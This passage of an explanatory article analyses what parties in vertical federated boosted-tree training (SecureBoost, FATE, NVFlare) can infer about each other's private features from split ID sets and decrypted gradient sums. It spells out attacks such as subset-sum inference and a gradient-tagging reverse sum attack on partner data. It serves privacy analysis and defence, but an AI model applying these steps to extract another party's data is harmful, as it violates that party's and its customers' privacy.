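# What each party in vertical federated tree learning can infer about other parties' features and splits

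## How do parties with different columns train one decision tree?

Vertical federated learning lets organisations that hold different facts about the same people train one machine-learning model without pooling their records. If all the data were in one table, with a row for each person and a column for each fact, each organisation would own some of the columns. In horizontal federated learning, every participant has the same columns but its own rows, as when phones jointly learn to predict the next word.

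Parties in vertical federated learning usually come from different lines of business. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) describes how WeBank, a Chinese bank, worked with an invoice agency on risk models for its business customers. *Privacy Preserving Vertical Federated Learning for Tree-based Models* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2020) describes a credit-card model that would benefit from both a bank's data on account balances and a fintech company's data on online transactions.

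Decision trees suit this kind of tabular data. Each split in a tree compares one feature with a threshold and sends a sample left or right, until the sample reaches a leaf that holds a prediction. When the columns belong to different organisations, the organisation whose feature a split uses is called the split owner, and it keeps the feature and the threshold to itself.

In a small example, a bank and a retailer have eight customers in common. The bank knows each customer's income and whether the customer defaulted on a loan. The retailer knows each customer's monthly spend.

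| ID | Income (bank) | Defaulted (bank) | Monthly spend (retailer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | yes | 900 |
| 2 | 60 | yes | 800 |
| 3 | 25 | no | 300 |
| 4 | 40 | yes | 650 |
| 5 | 50 | no | 200 |
| 6 | 30 | no | 600 |
| 7 | 90 | no | 700 |
| 8 | 80 | no | 100 |

The bank wants to predict default, and suspects that spending would help.

### Lining up the rows

Before training, the two companies have to find out which customers they share, ideally without revealing their other customers. They usually do this with private set intersection. *Bifrost* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version that relies on elliptic curves, where multiplying a point by a number is easy but recovering the number from the result is infeasible.

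Both companies use the same public hash function H to turn each customer ID into a point on the curve. The bank picks a secret number α and the retailer a secret number β. The retailer multiplies each of its points by β and sends the results to the bank. The bank multiplies these by α and returns them in the same order, along with its own points, which it has multiplied by α and shuffled. The retailer then multiplies the bank's points by β. Since the order of multiplication makes no difference, a shared customer has the same value, αβH(ID), in both lists. The retailer can see which of its customers match and can tell the bank. It sees the bank's other customers only as points that it can't link to IDs.

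The method protects only the people outside the overlap. As Liu and colleagues point out, it still reveals the common IDs, so the retailer learns that customers 1 to 8 bank with this bank before training starts. Bifrost avoids this by producing the joined table as secret shares, which are random-looking parts that neither company can read alone. It reveals only the number of rows, but all later training must then run on shares. Another approach that Liu and colleagues review trains on the union of both customer lists and fills in synthetic data for the missing people, but it works only for unbalanced yes-or-no tasks and requires extra computation. The tree protocol described below uses ordinary alignment, and its messages refer to people by ID.

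### Roles and adversaries

The active party holds the labels and coordinates the training, and it usually has some features too. A passive party holds features but no labels. Here the bank is the active party and the retailer is the passive party, though a real project may have several passive parties.

How much a party can learn depends partly on how it behaves. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol exactly and then studies everything it received. A deviating (or "malicious") party breaks the protocol. For example, the bank might encrypt numbers of its own choosing instead of the true gradients, and the retailer could not tell the difference. Colluding parties pool what they have seen, though each may still follow the protocol. Collusion reveals more only when there are at least three parties, for instance when a second retailer shares what it has seen with the bank.

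Most security results in this field assume honest-but-curious parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive, so the proofs don't cover a bank that sends false numbers. Wu and colleagues make the same assumption, though they allow for more collusion than many others do, since their adversary may control all but one of the participants.

### How a boosted tree chooses its splits

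The trees in question are mostly boosted trees, in the style of the widely used program XGBoost. Boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects errors that the previous ones left. To build the next tree, the label holder computes two numbers for every sample: the gradient g and the Hessian h, which are the first and second derivatives of the loss (the measure of how wrong the current prediction is) with respect to the sample's score. For yes-or-no labels and the standard logistic loss, with p the current predicted probability and y equal to 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, they are

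g = p − y and h = p(1 − p).

Now suppose that a group of samples lands in one leaf, and that the leaf adds a weight w to the score of each. Let G be the sum of their gradients and H the sum of their Hessians. To second order, the loss changes by Gw + ½(H + λ)w², where λ penalises large weights. This is a parabola in w, and its lowest point gives the leaf weight:

w* = −G / (H + λ)

At that point the loss has fallen by ½G²/(H + λ). A split replaces one group with two, left (L) and right (R), each of which gets its own best weight. The gain from the split is therefore

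gain = ½ [ G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ) ] − γ

where γ is a fixed charge for the extra leaf. The labels enter both formulas only through sums of g and h. A party that could add up these numbers without reading them could help to find a good split, and this is the opening that the federated version uses.

In the example, λ and γ are 0 and the starting prediction is 0.5 for everyone. Customers 1, 2 and 4, who defaulted, have gradient 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the other five have +0.5. Every Hessian is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. At the root, G = 5 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 1 and H = 8 × 0.25 = 2, so G²/H = 0.5.

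The bank can test splits on its own column without help. Its best split is "income at most 20", which puts only customer 1 on the left. The left side has G = −0.5 and H = 0.25, the right side has G = 1.5 and H = 1.75, and the gain is ½(1 + 1.29 − 0.5) = 0.89. The split is weak because it isolates only one of the three defaulters.

### SecureBoost, message by message

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *SecureBoost*, worked out how to judge splits on the retailer's column by the same criterion as the other candidate splits. Their protocol is still the usual reference point. For example, *Networked Information Aggregation for Binary Classification* (2026) uses SecureBoost and its faster successor, SecureBoost+, to present vertical boosting.

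The retailer needs the gradients to score its feature, but the bank cannot send them openly. In the first tree a gradient of −0.5 simply means "defaulted". The bank therefore encrypts them with an additively homomorphic scheme, one that lets a party add numbers it cannot read. SecureBoost uses Paillier encryption. The bank publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt and keeps the secret key that decrypts. A number u becomes

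⟨u⟩ = aᵘ · rⁿ mod n²

where a and n belong to the public key and r is a fresh random number. If a second number v has the random number s, then multiplying the two ciphertexts adds the exponents:

⟨u⟩ · ⟨v⟩ = aᵘ⁺ᵛ · (rs)ⁿ mod n² = ⟨u + v⟩

The random factor matters here because the first tree has only two distinct gradients. If equal gradients gave equal ciphertexts, the retailer could sort the customers into two groups just by comparing them.

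Paillier encryption works on whole numbers, so practical systems scale and round the gradients first. *SecureBoost+* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) multiplies them by a power of two, usually 2⁵³, shifts them so that none is negative, and packs each gradient and its Hessian into a single ciphertext. With a million samples, the pair takes up 147 bits, well within the 1,023 or so that a 1,024-bit key allows. Packing halves the retailer's work without changing the logic of the protocol.

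The bank starts training by sending the retailer an encrypted gradient and an encrypted Hessian for each of the eight IDs, a total of sixteen ciphertexts in the unpacked version. The retailer also needs the node ID set, which lists the samples that reach the node being considered. At the root, the set contains all eight IDs.

The retailer has meanwhile divided its column into bins, ranges of spend whose members it counts together. SecureBoost places the boundaries at percentiles, so that the bins are about equally full. Within each bin the retailer multiplies the ciphertexts, which adds the hidden numbers, and it sends the encrypted totals back. These are the gradient sums, a term that covers the totals of the Hessians as well. The retailer cannot read them. Once the bank has decrypted them, they look like this:

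| Bin | Spend, known only to the retailer | Sum of gradients | Sum of Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|
| {5, 8} | up to 200 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 |
| {3, 6} | up to 600 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 |
| {4, 7} | up to 700 | −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 | 0.5 |
| {1, 2} | up to 900 | −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 | 0.5 |

The bank sees the last two columns of this table but not the first two. Liu and colleagues therefore class SecureBoost as a protocol that protects the data sent between the parties but leaves the aggregated gradients visible to the active party.

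Four bins allow three cuts. The bank adds up the bins to the left of each cut, subtracts from the node's totals to get the right side, and applies the gain formula:

| Cut | Left: G, H | Right: G, H | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| after the first bin | 1, 0.5 | 0, 1.5 | ½(2 + 0 − 0.5) = 0.75 |
| after the second bin | 2, 1 | −1, 1 | ½(4 + 1 − 0.5) = 2.25 |
| after the third bin | 2, 1.5 | −1, 0.5 | ½(2.67 + 2 − 0.5) = 2.08 |

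The second cut beats the other two and also the bank's own 0.89. (The published pseudocode leaves out the ½ and the γ when it compares cuts, which does not affect the winner.)

At this point the bank knows that it wants to split on the retailer's first feature, after the second bin, but not what the feature is or what value the cut falls at. *Tree-based Models for Vertical Federated Learning* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2025) calls such a result a "pointer". A pointer might be "fifth feature, 120th-ranked value", which only the party that owns the feature can translate into "age" and "45". The bank sends its pointer to the retailer, which looks it up and finds "monthly spend at most 600".

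The retailer, now the split owner, stores the feature and threshold in a private lookup table as record 1. It then divides the customers and sends the bank the record number and the left-hand ID set, {3, 5, 6, 8}. The bank gets the right-hand set, {1, 2, 4, 7}, by subtraction and labels the root "retailer, record 1" in its copy of the tree. The parties later use the record number to pass a new customer down the tree at prediction time.

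This last message contains unencrypted IDs, which every party needs to continue. The retailer cannot compute a node's bin sums without knowing which IDs are in the node. Chen and colleagues' SecureBoost+ sends the split owner's assignment to all parties after each split. Wu and colleagues avoid revealing the IDs by training with encrypted ID sets, which takes more resources.

### The rest of the tree

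The left-hand node {3, 5, 6, 8} contains no defaulters. A group of k non-defaulters has G = 0.5k and H = 0.25k, so G²/H = k. This value is 4 for the whole node, and the values for the two sides of any cut also sum to 4. The gain is therefore 0, and the node becomes a leaf.

The right-hand node {1, 2, 4, 7} has G = −1 and H = 1. The retailer again returns its encrypted sums, this time for two occupied bins, {4, 7} and {1, 2}. The cut between them gains ½(0 + 2 − 1) = 0.5. The bank does better alone with "income at most 60". Customers 1, 2 and 4 go left, with G = −1.5 and H = 0.75, and customer 7 goes right, with G = 0.5 and H = 0.25:

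gain = ½ [ (−1.5)²/0.75 + 0.5²/0.25 − (−1)²/1 ] = ½(3 + 1 − 1) = 1.5

So the bank owns this split and stores the threshold itself. The retailer never sees "income" or "60".

The leaf-weight formula then gives the weights of the three leaves. The leaf {3, 5, 6, 8} gets −2/1 = −2, the leaf {1, 2, 4} gets 1.5/0.75 = 2, and the leaf {7} gets −0.5/0.25 = −2. A starting prediction of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0, so after this tree the three defaulters have a score of 2, or a predicted default probability of about 0.88, and the others have a score of −2, or a probability of about 0.12. This example uses the full weights, but Cheng and colleagues scaled them by a learning rate of 0.3 in their experiments. The new predictions change the gradients, so the bank encrypts and sends a fresh set for the next tree.

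The tree is the same one that XGBoost would have grown from the pooled table with the same bins and settings. Cheng and colleagues call this property lossless. They argue that the encrypted sums decrypt to exactly the sums a central computer would have calculated, so every comparison of gains has the same result. This is a large part of the protocol's appeal to industry. It also means that the bank learns exact values from whatever it decrypts.

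Several open-source systems run this exchange, and they differ in how well they protect privacy. In *Hetero SecureBoost*, the implementation SecureBoost's developers wrote for the FATE platform, the passive party sends an encoded name for each feature and bin value along with its sums. In the SecureBoost+ version, it sends running totals from the lowest bin upwards, shuffled and labelled with arbitrary identifiers to hide which feature each total belongs to. Encrypting the gradients is optional in both FedTree and NVFlare, NVIDIA's toolkit for federated training. NVFlare's guide describes protecting gradients as the primary goal and masking split values as a secondary one. NVFlare can mask split values only when XGBoost runs on CPUs, not GPUs, so a passive party that assumes its thresholds are private may want to check the configuration.

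The names for the parties differ between software systems. SecureBoost+ calls the label holder the "guest" and the other parties "hosts", whereas in FedTree the label holder is the "host".

Qian and colleagues distinguish label-scattering designs such as SecureBoost, in which the active party sends out label information, from feature-gathering designs. In a feature-gathering design, the passive parties send the active party the rank order of their samples, usually with some noise, and the active party does nearly all the computing. This needs much less encryption, but it directly reveals the kind of feature information that SecureBoost tries to withhold.

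### The earlier protocols of Vaidya and Clifton

In *Privacy-Preserving Decision Trees over Vertically Partitioned Data*, Vaidya and Clifton (2005) built a single tree across any number of sites, only one of which had to know the classes. They adapted ID3, which splits on categorical features and scores each split by how much it reduces entropy, a measure of how mixed the classes are. Calculating entropy requires only counts of the samples of each class that reach the node and that would reach each of its children.

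Each site keeps a private filter of the values its own attributes must have for a sample to reach the node, and lists the samples that pass. The samples that reach the node are those on every site's list. A cryptographic protocol computes the size of that intersection without revealing its members. The sites run it once for each class, and the site with the classes submits only its samples of that class. If the retailer treated its four bins as categories, it would submit {5, 8} for the first bin. The bank would submit its defaulters {1, 2, 4} and then its non-defaulters {3, 5, 6, 7, 8}, and the counts would be 0 and 2. The remaining bins would give 0 and 2, 1 and 1, and 2 and 0.

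Vaidya and Clifton state explicitly what their protocol leaks. All sites learn the shape of the tree and which site is responsible for each node, but not which attribute the node uses. They also learn class counts at some nodes, although only the site with the labels knows which class is which. The protocol also reveals each site's best gain at every node, which a secure comparison would prevent. The proof covers only honest-but-curious parties.

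The method is also slow. With c classes and r attributes of p values each, a node requires c(1 + pr) secure intersections, and each intersection requires every site to encrypt every other site's list. Two classes and two four-valued attributes require 18 intersections per node. A later journal version, *Privacy-Preserving decision trees over vertically partitioned data* by Vaidya, Clifton and colleagues, added experiments on the method's practical overhead.

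Cheng and colleagues object that this approach handles only discrete data and reveals how the classes are distributed over an attribute. The first objection is fair, but the second also applies to what the bank learns in their own protocol, SecureBoost, at least in the first tree. When every Hessian is 0.25, a Hessian sum of 0.5 means two customers, and a gradient sum of 1 then means that neither defaulted. The bank can therefore work out the class counts 0 and 2, 0 and 2, 1 and 1, 2 and 0, which are the same counts the older method would have produced. Under SecureBoost, the retailer sees only ciphertexts instead of class counts, but it receives the list of people at every node it helps to split. Under the 2005 protocol, a site could work out such a list only where its own splits were enough to determine it.

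## What does each party see, and what does a hidden threshold conceal?

In SecureBoost, the party that owns a split keeps its feature and threshold private, but the bank still learns which customers fall on each side. The table shows what the bank and the retailer from the worked example see during training.

| Information | Bank (active party) | Retailer (passive party) |
|---|---|---|
| Node ID sets | Every node | Every node it helps to evaluate |
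| Split owners | Every node | Its own nodes; with two parties, the rest must be the bank's |
| Feature and bin index of a chosen split | Yes in the published algorithm; a code in FATE | Only for its own features |
| Gradient sums | All of them, after decryption | Its own, as ciphertexts |
| Leaf weights | All of them | None, if the leaves stay with the bank |
| Feature names | Its own | Its own |
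| Thresholds | Its own | Its own |

A log in FATE's *Hetero-SecureBoost Tutorial* shows how much of the tree's shape the passive party can see. The example trains three trees on 569 breast-cancer samples. In the third tree, the label holder found a node it could not split further. The passive party's program then dropped five samples and counted six nodes in the next layer instead of eight. The program could not have dropped those five samples without identifying them.

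In the abstract of the SecureBoost paper, Cheng and colleagues write that the system "reveals no information of each private data provider", but in their security discussion they acknowledge that the active party learns the ID set of every node, the owner of every split, and the gradient sums on both sides of every candidate cut. They suggest that the parties could compare candidates under encryption so that the active party learns only each party's best sums, but this would slow training considerably. They consider the leak of ID sets and split owners practically unavoidable because preventing it would make prediction much less efficient.

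The remedy they develop in detail protects the bank's labels, not the retailer's features. The bank, as the active party, builds the first tree from its own features alone. FATE's *Tree Models* documentation lists this option as "complete_secure", and it is off by default. From the second tree on, the bank sees as much of the retailer's splits as it would without the option.

### Name, index and threshold

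"Hidden split" can mean that the split owner withholds the feature's name, its index or the threshold value. In the example, the name is "monthly spend", the index is "first feature, after the second bin" and the threshold is 600.

Without the name, the bank does not know what the split measures, though it may be able to guess. Without the threshold, it does not know the value at which the split divides the data. With the index, the bank can tell whether two splits use the same feature and, if they do, combine what it learns from each.

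In the published algorithm, the bank sees the index. The retailer's encrypted sums form a grid, with a row for each feature and a column for each bin, and the bank identifies the best split by its position. The bank therefore knows how many features the retailer contributed, how many bins each has, and which splits in the finished model share a feature.

None of these forms of hiding changes the ID set. If a retailer withheld the name, index and threshold, the bank would still receive the list {3, 5, 6, 8}.

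### What current software masks

FATE now masks the index with the codes described earlier. According to FATE's documentation, the active party returns the code of the winning cut instead of its position.

How well this works depends on whether the codes change from node to node, which FATE's developers do not specify in the documentation. In a slide explaining the design, they label the nodes of a sample tree with codes such as A-L2 and B-L3, and note that neither party knows what the other's codes mean. Each of those two codes appears at two nodes. The slide is only an illustration, but if the software reuses codes in the same way, the bank can see that two nodes apply the same test.

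Reports on the finished model can also help the bank link splits. Since version 1.8, FATE has given the label holder only anonymous importance scores for the other parties' features, "due to the safety concern". But if a score is based on how often the trees use a feature, the bank may still learn that, say, five of the retailer's splits belong to one unnamed feature.

In *MP FedXGB*, a federated version of XGBoost based on secret sharing, parties refer to each other's features by random indices. This hides a feature's position in its owner's table, but if its index stays the same throughout training, the other parties can still tell which splits use that feature.

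Encrypting the gradients does not hide the thresholds, so thresholds need separate protection. In *Implement secure boost scheme*, ZiyueXu77 (2024) proposed a change to XGBoost's code to stop participants' real cut values from leaking, and described it as independent of the encryption.

### From one split to a ranking

The first split in the example sent customers 3, 5, 6 and 8 to the left. The bank learns from this whether each customer's value for the retailer's first feature is at most some unknown threshold.

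It also gives the bank a partial ranking. By convention, values at or below the threshold go left, so everyone on the left has a lower value than everyone on the right. The bank can now order 4 × 4 = 16 of the 28 pairs among the eight customers, but not the pairs within either group. If a program swapped left and right at random, the bank would not know which group was higher unless it already knew the order of two customers in different groups.

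The bank can use this information without knowing the feature's name or threshold. For example, all three defaulters are in the right-hand group. The bank could also add the left-right column to another model of the same customers, such as one that sets overdraft limits, without involving the retailer again.

Now suppose that the retailer uses finer bins and that, at the root of a later tree, the best cut is "spend at most 300". The retailer returns the left-hand set {3, 5, 8}. The index tells the bank that this is the same feature as before, and the new list fits entirely inside the earlier one, {3, 5, 6, 8}. The new threshold must therefore be the lower of the two. Customer 6 is above it but not above the earlier threshold, so the bank can put the customers in this order:

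{3, 5, 8}, then {6}, then {1, 2, 4, 7}

The bank can now order 19 of the 28 pairs and has singled out customer 6, without seeing any feature values. *Vertical XGBoost*, from the documentation for another federated learning framework, XFL, says that sending sums by bin leaks neither the feature values nor "their comparative relationship". Even if that were true of the sums, a label holder that learns who goes left at another party's split learns a comparative relationship from the split itself.

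### Linking splits without an index

If the retailer masks the index, the bank can often link root splits on the same feature by checking whether one left-hand set fits inside the other. Two cuts on the same feature always pass this test, while cuts on unrelated features seldom do, at least when the groups are large. With eight customers, a random group of three fits inside a given group of four in 4 of 56 cases (about 7%). With 1,000 customers, the chance that a random group of 400 fits inside a given group of 500 is less than 1 in 10¹²⁰.

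Related features are harder to tell apart with this test. Customers who spend more probably also visit the shop more often, so a cut on visits might nearly fit inside a cut on spend, though a single customer out of place is enough to fail the test. If two features rank everyone identically, the bank may confuse them, but the ranking it derives will still be right for both. The test is weakest for very small groups, because two random customers both fall inside a given half of the customer list about a quarter of the time.

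The bank learns less from splits lower in a tree, because they cover only some of the customers. Suppose the bank first splits on "income at most 40", which sends customers 1, 3, 4 and 6 to the left, and the retailer then splits this node at a spend of 300. Only customer 3 goes left. Combining this with the split at 600, the bank can infer that customer 3 spends less than customer 6, who spends less than customers 1 and 4. It knows only that customers 5 and 8 are in the lower half, so it cannot compare either of them with customer 3 or 6.

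A later split can supply the missing information if the bank can tell that it uses the same threshold. The bank can tell most easily when the retailer fixes its bins once, before the first tree, as in SecureBoost+, because the same index then always refers to the same value. Cheng and colleagues' published pseudocode instead repeats the binning step at each node, so the second bin of one node may have different boundaries from the second bin of another.

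### How the number of groups grows

Each new threshold that covers all the customers divides one existing group in two. With k different thresholds on a feature, the bank can therefore distinguish at most k + 1 groups, and it knows their order.

Although the number of groups grows slowly, the ranking becomes informative quickly. If the k + 1 groups are equally large, two randomly chosen people fall into the same group with a probability of about 1/(k + 1). The bank can order them in all other cases, a share of k/(k + 1):

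| Thresholds on one feature | Ordered groups | Pairs the bank can order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 75% |
| 7 | 8 | 88% |
| 31 | 32 | 97% |

So the first well-placed split reveals the order of half of all pairs. These figures are for large numbers of people. In the example with eight customers, one split revealed slightly more, at 57%.

The number of bins limits how finely the bank can order customers by a feature. By default, FATE divides each feature into 32 bins, which allow 31 thresholds. With 10,000 customers, even splits at all 31 thresholds would leave about 312 people in each group, and the bank could not order the people within a group from the splits alone.

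Model size also matters because it limits how many times the model can split on a feature. FATE's documentation gives defaults of five trees and a maximum depth of three. A tree of that depth has at most seven splits, so the model has at most 35, spread over all the parties' features. A small model may use a given feature only once or twice. Industrial models with hundreds of trees can split on the same feature many more times.

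These counts hold if the bank follows the protocol and always chooses the cut with the highest gain. The retailer cannot check this, because it cannot decrypt the sums. A bank that broke the protocol could instead request the cuts that would add most to its ranking, though this would make the model somewhat less accurate.

### Known values reveal the threshold

If the bank knows some of the values, it can use the ranking to estimate the rest. It might know some from customers' card payments to the retailer or from a loan application that lists monthly expenses.

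Suppose the bank knows that customer 6 spends 600 a month and customer 4 spends 650. In the first split, customer 6 went left, so the threshold is at least 600. Customer 4 went right, so the threshold is below 650. The bank now knows the hidden threshold to within 50. It also knows that, of the other customers, 3, 5 and 8 spend less than 650, and 1, 2 and 7 spend more than 600.

The second split tightens one of these bounds. Customer 6 went right, so the second threshold is below 600, which means customers 3, 5 and 8 spend less than 600. In a larger population, people whose spending falls between two thresholds get both an upper and a lower bound.

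The more customers' spending the bank knows, the more precisely it can locate the threshold. If it knows the spending of m randomly chosen customers, an average of about 2/(m + 1) of all customers fall between the two known customers on either side of a typical threshold. With 99 known customers, that is 2%. The gap in spending between those two may still be wide if few people spend close to the threshold.

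Public statistics can help the bank estimate the threshold even when it knows no individual values. The size of the left-hand group gives the share of customers at or below the threshold. If 30% go left and the bank suspects that the feature is age, it can look up the age below which 30% of the population falls. The estimate will be less accurate the more the shared customers differ from the general population.

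Known values can also reveal the feature's name. Suppose the bank knows how much ten of the customers spend and wants to test whether a split uses spending. Ten people can go left and right in 1,024 ways, but only 11 of these put all the lower spenders on the left and all the higher spenders on the right (counting the two in which everyone goes the same way). An unrelated feature that divides people evenly would fit by chance about 1% of the time. A closely related feature, such as the number of purchases, could fit more often, so one split may not be enough to tell them apart.

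Li, Bao and colleagues (2021) also link thresholds to personal data in *Privacy Threats Analysis to Secure Federated Learning*. They point out that the label holder can follow each training sample's path through the tree, so every threshold it recovers gives it a range for the feature's value among the people who passed through that node. They recovered the thresholds by querying the finished model, whereas a bank with enough known customers can estimate them during training.

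### Yes-or-no features and rare categories

A hidden threshold leaves the bank with some uncertainty about each person's value for a numerical feature such as spend, but almost none for a yes-or-no feature. If the retailer records store-card holders as 1 and everyone else as 0, any threshold between 0 and 1 divides them the same way, so a single split that covers all the customers gives the bank the entire column. The bank lacks only the feature's name. If it already knows whether each of ten customers holds a card, it can test the guess that the column records card holding. An unrelated, evenly divided feature would match all ten with a probability of only 1 in 1,024.

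In the published algorithm, the bank sees how many bins each feature has. A feature with two bins is probably a yes-or-no fact, so the bank may recognise it as one before any split uses it.

Features with several categories take a few more splits to expose. Qian and colleagues note that a tree can split a categorical feature by testing whether it equals a particular value. If the retailer assigns each customer to one of five regions, each such split reveals which customers share one region, and four splits are enough to identify all five groups.

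Rare categories are the most sensitive. Suppose 12 of 10,000 shared customers buy glucose test strips from the retailer. A split on this feature would give the bank a list of 12 people with something unusual in common. If the bank knew from its own payment records that three of them had diabetes, it might guess the same about the other nine.

Masked codes may not hide a feature that separates a few people from everyone else. In SecureBoost+, the bank receives the number of samples that each candidate cut sends left, because it needs this count to undo the shift that made the packed gradients positive. For continuous features with 32 equally full bins, the counts at the root all fall near the same multiples of 312, so the bank learns little from them about which feature is which. A count of 9,988 would stand out, and the bank would learn from it that one of the retailer's features separates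 12 people from everyone else. It would learn who those people were only if it chose that cut.

Such a split will not often be chosen at the root, since separating 12 people out of 10,000 usually improves the predictions less than a more even split does. It has a better chance deeper in the tree, where there are fewer people to divide. FATE's default settings permit it because they allow a leaf to hold a single sample. A minimum leaf size above 12 would block the split that isolates the 12 customers, but it would not protect a yes-or-no feature that divides people evenly, where one permitted split still reveals everyone's answer.

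## Can the label holder read feature order from gradient sums?

The bank learns much more about the retailer's features than the splits it chooses. To find the best split at each node, it decrypts a gradient sum for every bin of every feature, and most of these bins belong to cuts that never enter the tree. Encryption hides the labels from the retailer but does not protect the retailer's data from the bank, which holds the secret key.

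With FATE's defaults of 32 bins and a depth of three, a retailer with ten features sends up to 2,240 gradient sums per tree, and as many Hessian sums, for at most seven splits. Newer systems can produce far more. In *Secure Federated XGBoost with CUDA-accelerated Homomorphic Encryption via NVIDIA FLARE*, Xu, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) tested 256 bins and a depth of five. The passive party in their credit-card fraud data had 18 features, which allows about 143,000 gradient sums per tree. They mention that curious participants might use these sums to learn about other parties' features. In their vertical design, however, the active party still decrypts the sums, and the encryption mainly protects the labels from passive parties.

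The vendor with the labels also decrypts all the sums in *Vertical Federated Learning for Failure-Cause Identification in Disaggregated Microwave Networks* (2025), where equipment vendors use FedTree to diagnose faults together. In *Bilateral Differentially Private Vertical Federated Boosted Decision Trees*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) say more generally that methods based on homomorphic encryption leave the passive party's features unprotected.

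If the bank could work out who is in each bin, it would know the feature's bin order, meaning each customer's bin and how the bins rank. It would then know as much as it would from splitting all the customers at every threshold.

### Inference that follows the protocol

In the example, the bank can start at the root, before the retailer has sent it any left-hand list. It can work out class counts from the first tree's sums, and these show that the top two bins contain all three defaulters and one non-defaulter, whom it cannot yet identify.

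The retailer's split then sends customers 1, 2, 4 and 7 to the right. At this node, the retailer's two occupied bins each hold two people, and their sums are 0 for the lower bin and −1 for the upper. The lower bin must contain one defaulter and one non-defaulter. Customer 7 is the only non-defaulter at the node, so the bank learns that customer 7 is in the lower bin and spends less than both people in the upper one. The bank then splits this node by income, so it learned this from a cut it never used.

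The label holder still cannot tell which of customers 1, 2 and 4 shares the lower bin with customer 7, because all three have a gradient of −0.5. Customers become easier to tell apart in later trees, because after the first tree a customer's gradient depends on both the label and the leaf the customer landed in. If every tree has eight leaves, there can be up to 16 different gradients in the second tree, 128 in the third and 1,024 in the fourth.

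Suppose the same four customers are together again at a node of a later tree, where customers 1, 2, 4 and 7 have gradients of −0.31, −0.12, −0.45 and 0.27. The retailer's lower bin now sums to −0.18 and its upper bin to −0.43. The bank can try every combination and find that only the gradients of customers 4 and 7 add up to −0.18, so it knows that those two are in the lower bin and customers 1 and 2 are in the upper bin.

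*Mitigating Leakage in Federated Learning with Trusted Hardware* (Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos, 2020) describes this inference with an even smaller example. Three people have gradients of −1, 0.6 and 0.2, and feature values of 20, 30 and 15, which the passive party holds. The passive party's first cut gives gradient sums of 0.2 on the left and −0.4 on the right, so the third person must be alone on the left. The second cut gives −0.8 and 0.6, so the second person is alone on the right. The active party has now learned the complete order while following the protocol.

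### When the sums become ambiguous

This is a subset-sum problem, which means finding the numbers in a list that add up to a given total. It is easy when the groups are small. If 100 people reach a node and three of them are in a bin, the bank has only 161,700 groups to check. At SecureBoost+'s usual precision of 53 binary places, a wrong group will rarely produce the right total unless it only swaps people with identical gradients. The easy cases tend to come deep in the tree, where few people reach each node and the bank already knows who they are.

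With 1,000 people at a node and 31 in a bin, there are about 10⁵⁹ possible groups. At the same precision, a pair of gradient and Hessian sums can take fewer than 10³⁵ values. On average, about 10²⁴ groups would match each pair, so the bank could not tell which one was right, however much computing power it had.

*Secure Summation via Subset Sums* (2019) uses the difficulty of this problem to protect gradients in distributed training. Its guarantee assumes that the candidate numbers are uniformly random, that half of them belong to the sum, and that there are as many of them as there are bits in each one. For a gradient and a Hessian of 53 bits each, this would mean 106 people at a node, with 53 of them in one bin. The retailer can't rely on this guarantee, because with 32 bins a typical bin at that node would hold three or four people, and real gradients are not uniformly random.

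The bank can also combine sums from different trees. If the retailer fixes its bins before the first tree, each bin holds the same people at every root, but their gradients keep changing. In the case with 1,000 people, the sums from two trees would in principle be enough to single out one group, though finding it could still be impractical. With enough trees, the bank could use ordinary linear algebra instead of searching. It gets two equations per bin from each root and more from the nodes below, so a few hundred trees could supply the 1,000 independent equations it needs. The bank would have to know which sums belonged to the same bin, and it could never separate two people who had the same label and always landed in the same leaves.

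Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos tested how accurately a bank could guess people's values from the order. They used a public financial dataset of 150,000 people and assumed the bank knew the approximate distribution of each feature in steps of 10%, as it might from a census. The bank guessed 78% of ages to within two years and 81% of salaries to within $1,000. Almost all its guesses were within five years for age and $2,000 for salary. When the bank knew only the lowest and highest values, the order still improved its guesses, but they were not very accurate.

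These results show how useful the order is to a bank that already has it. The description of the experiment starts with the inferred order and does not explain how it was extracted from sums over so many people. With 32 equally full bins, each bin at the root would contain about 4,700 people, which is far too many for a direct search.

### Tagging the gradients

The bank can avoid the search by sending gradients that are easier to tell apart. *Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes one version of this, the reverse sum attack, in which the bank hides a tag for each person in gradient digits too small to affect training.

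In the example, the bank might alter the first-tree gradients of the four right-hand customers like this:

| Customer | True gradient | Tagged gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.499999 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.49999 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.4999 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.501 |

The bank has added 1 in a different decimal place to each customer's gradient. The retailer sees only ciphertexts and adds them as usual. Its lower bin now sums to 0.0011 instead of 0, and the two 1s are in the places assigned to customers 4 and 7. The upper bin sums to −0.999989, which is −1 plus 0.000011, so it contains customers 1 and 2. The bank could not have learned this from the true gradients in the first tree.

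Paillier encryption leaves plenty of room for tags. Weng and colleagues assume that a gradient takes up 64 bits of a 1,024-bit number and that the software normally fills the other 960 bits with zeros. The attacker puts the tags in those 960 bits. The Hessians have the same amount of spare room, so the attacker can tag some people in the gradients and others in the Hessians.

To tag more people than there are bits, the attacker assigns several people to the same digit. In base 16, for example, up to 15 people can share a digit, because it can count to 15 before it carries over. The digit then shows how many people from the group are in the bin, but not which ones, so each tag also contains a random number. In one of the paper's examples, two people have the hexadecimal tags 30001 and 20010, which add up to 50011. The last two digits show that the bin contains one tagged person from each of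 the two groups. The attacker then looks for a pair whose random numbers add up to 5 and finds the people with 3 and 2.

### How many people the attack exposed

Weng and colleagues tested the attack on FATE's implementation of SecureBoost. Their Credit dataset contained the payment records of 30,000 bank customers, 80% of whom they used for training. The attacker had the labels and 13 features, and the victim had 10 features. They counted a success when the attacker placed a tagged person in exactly the right bin.

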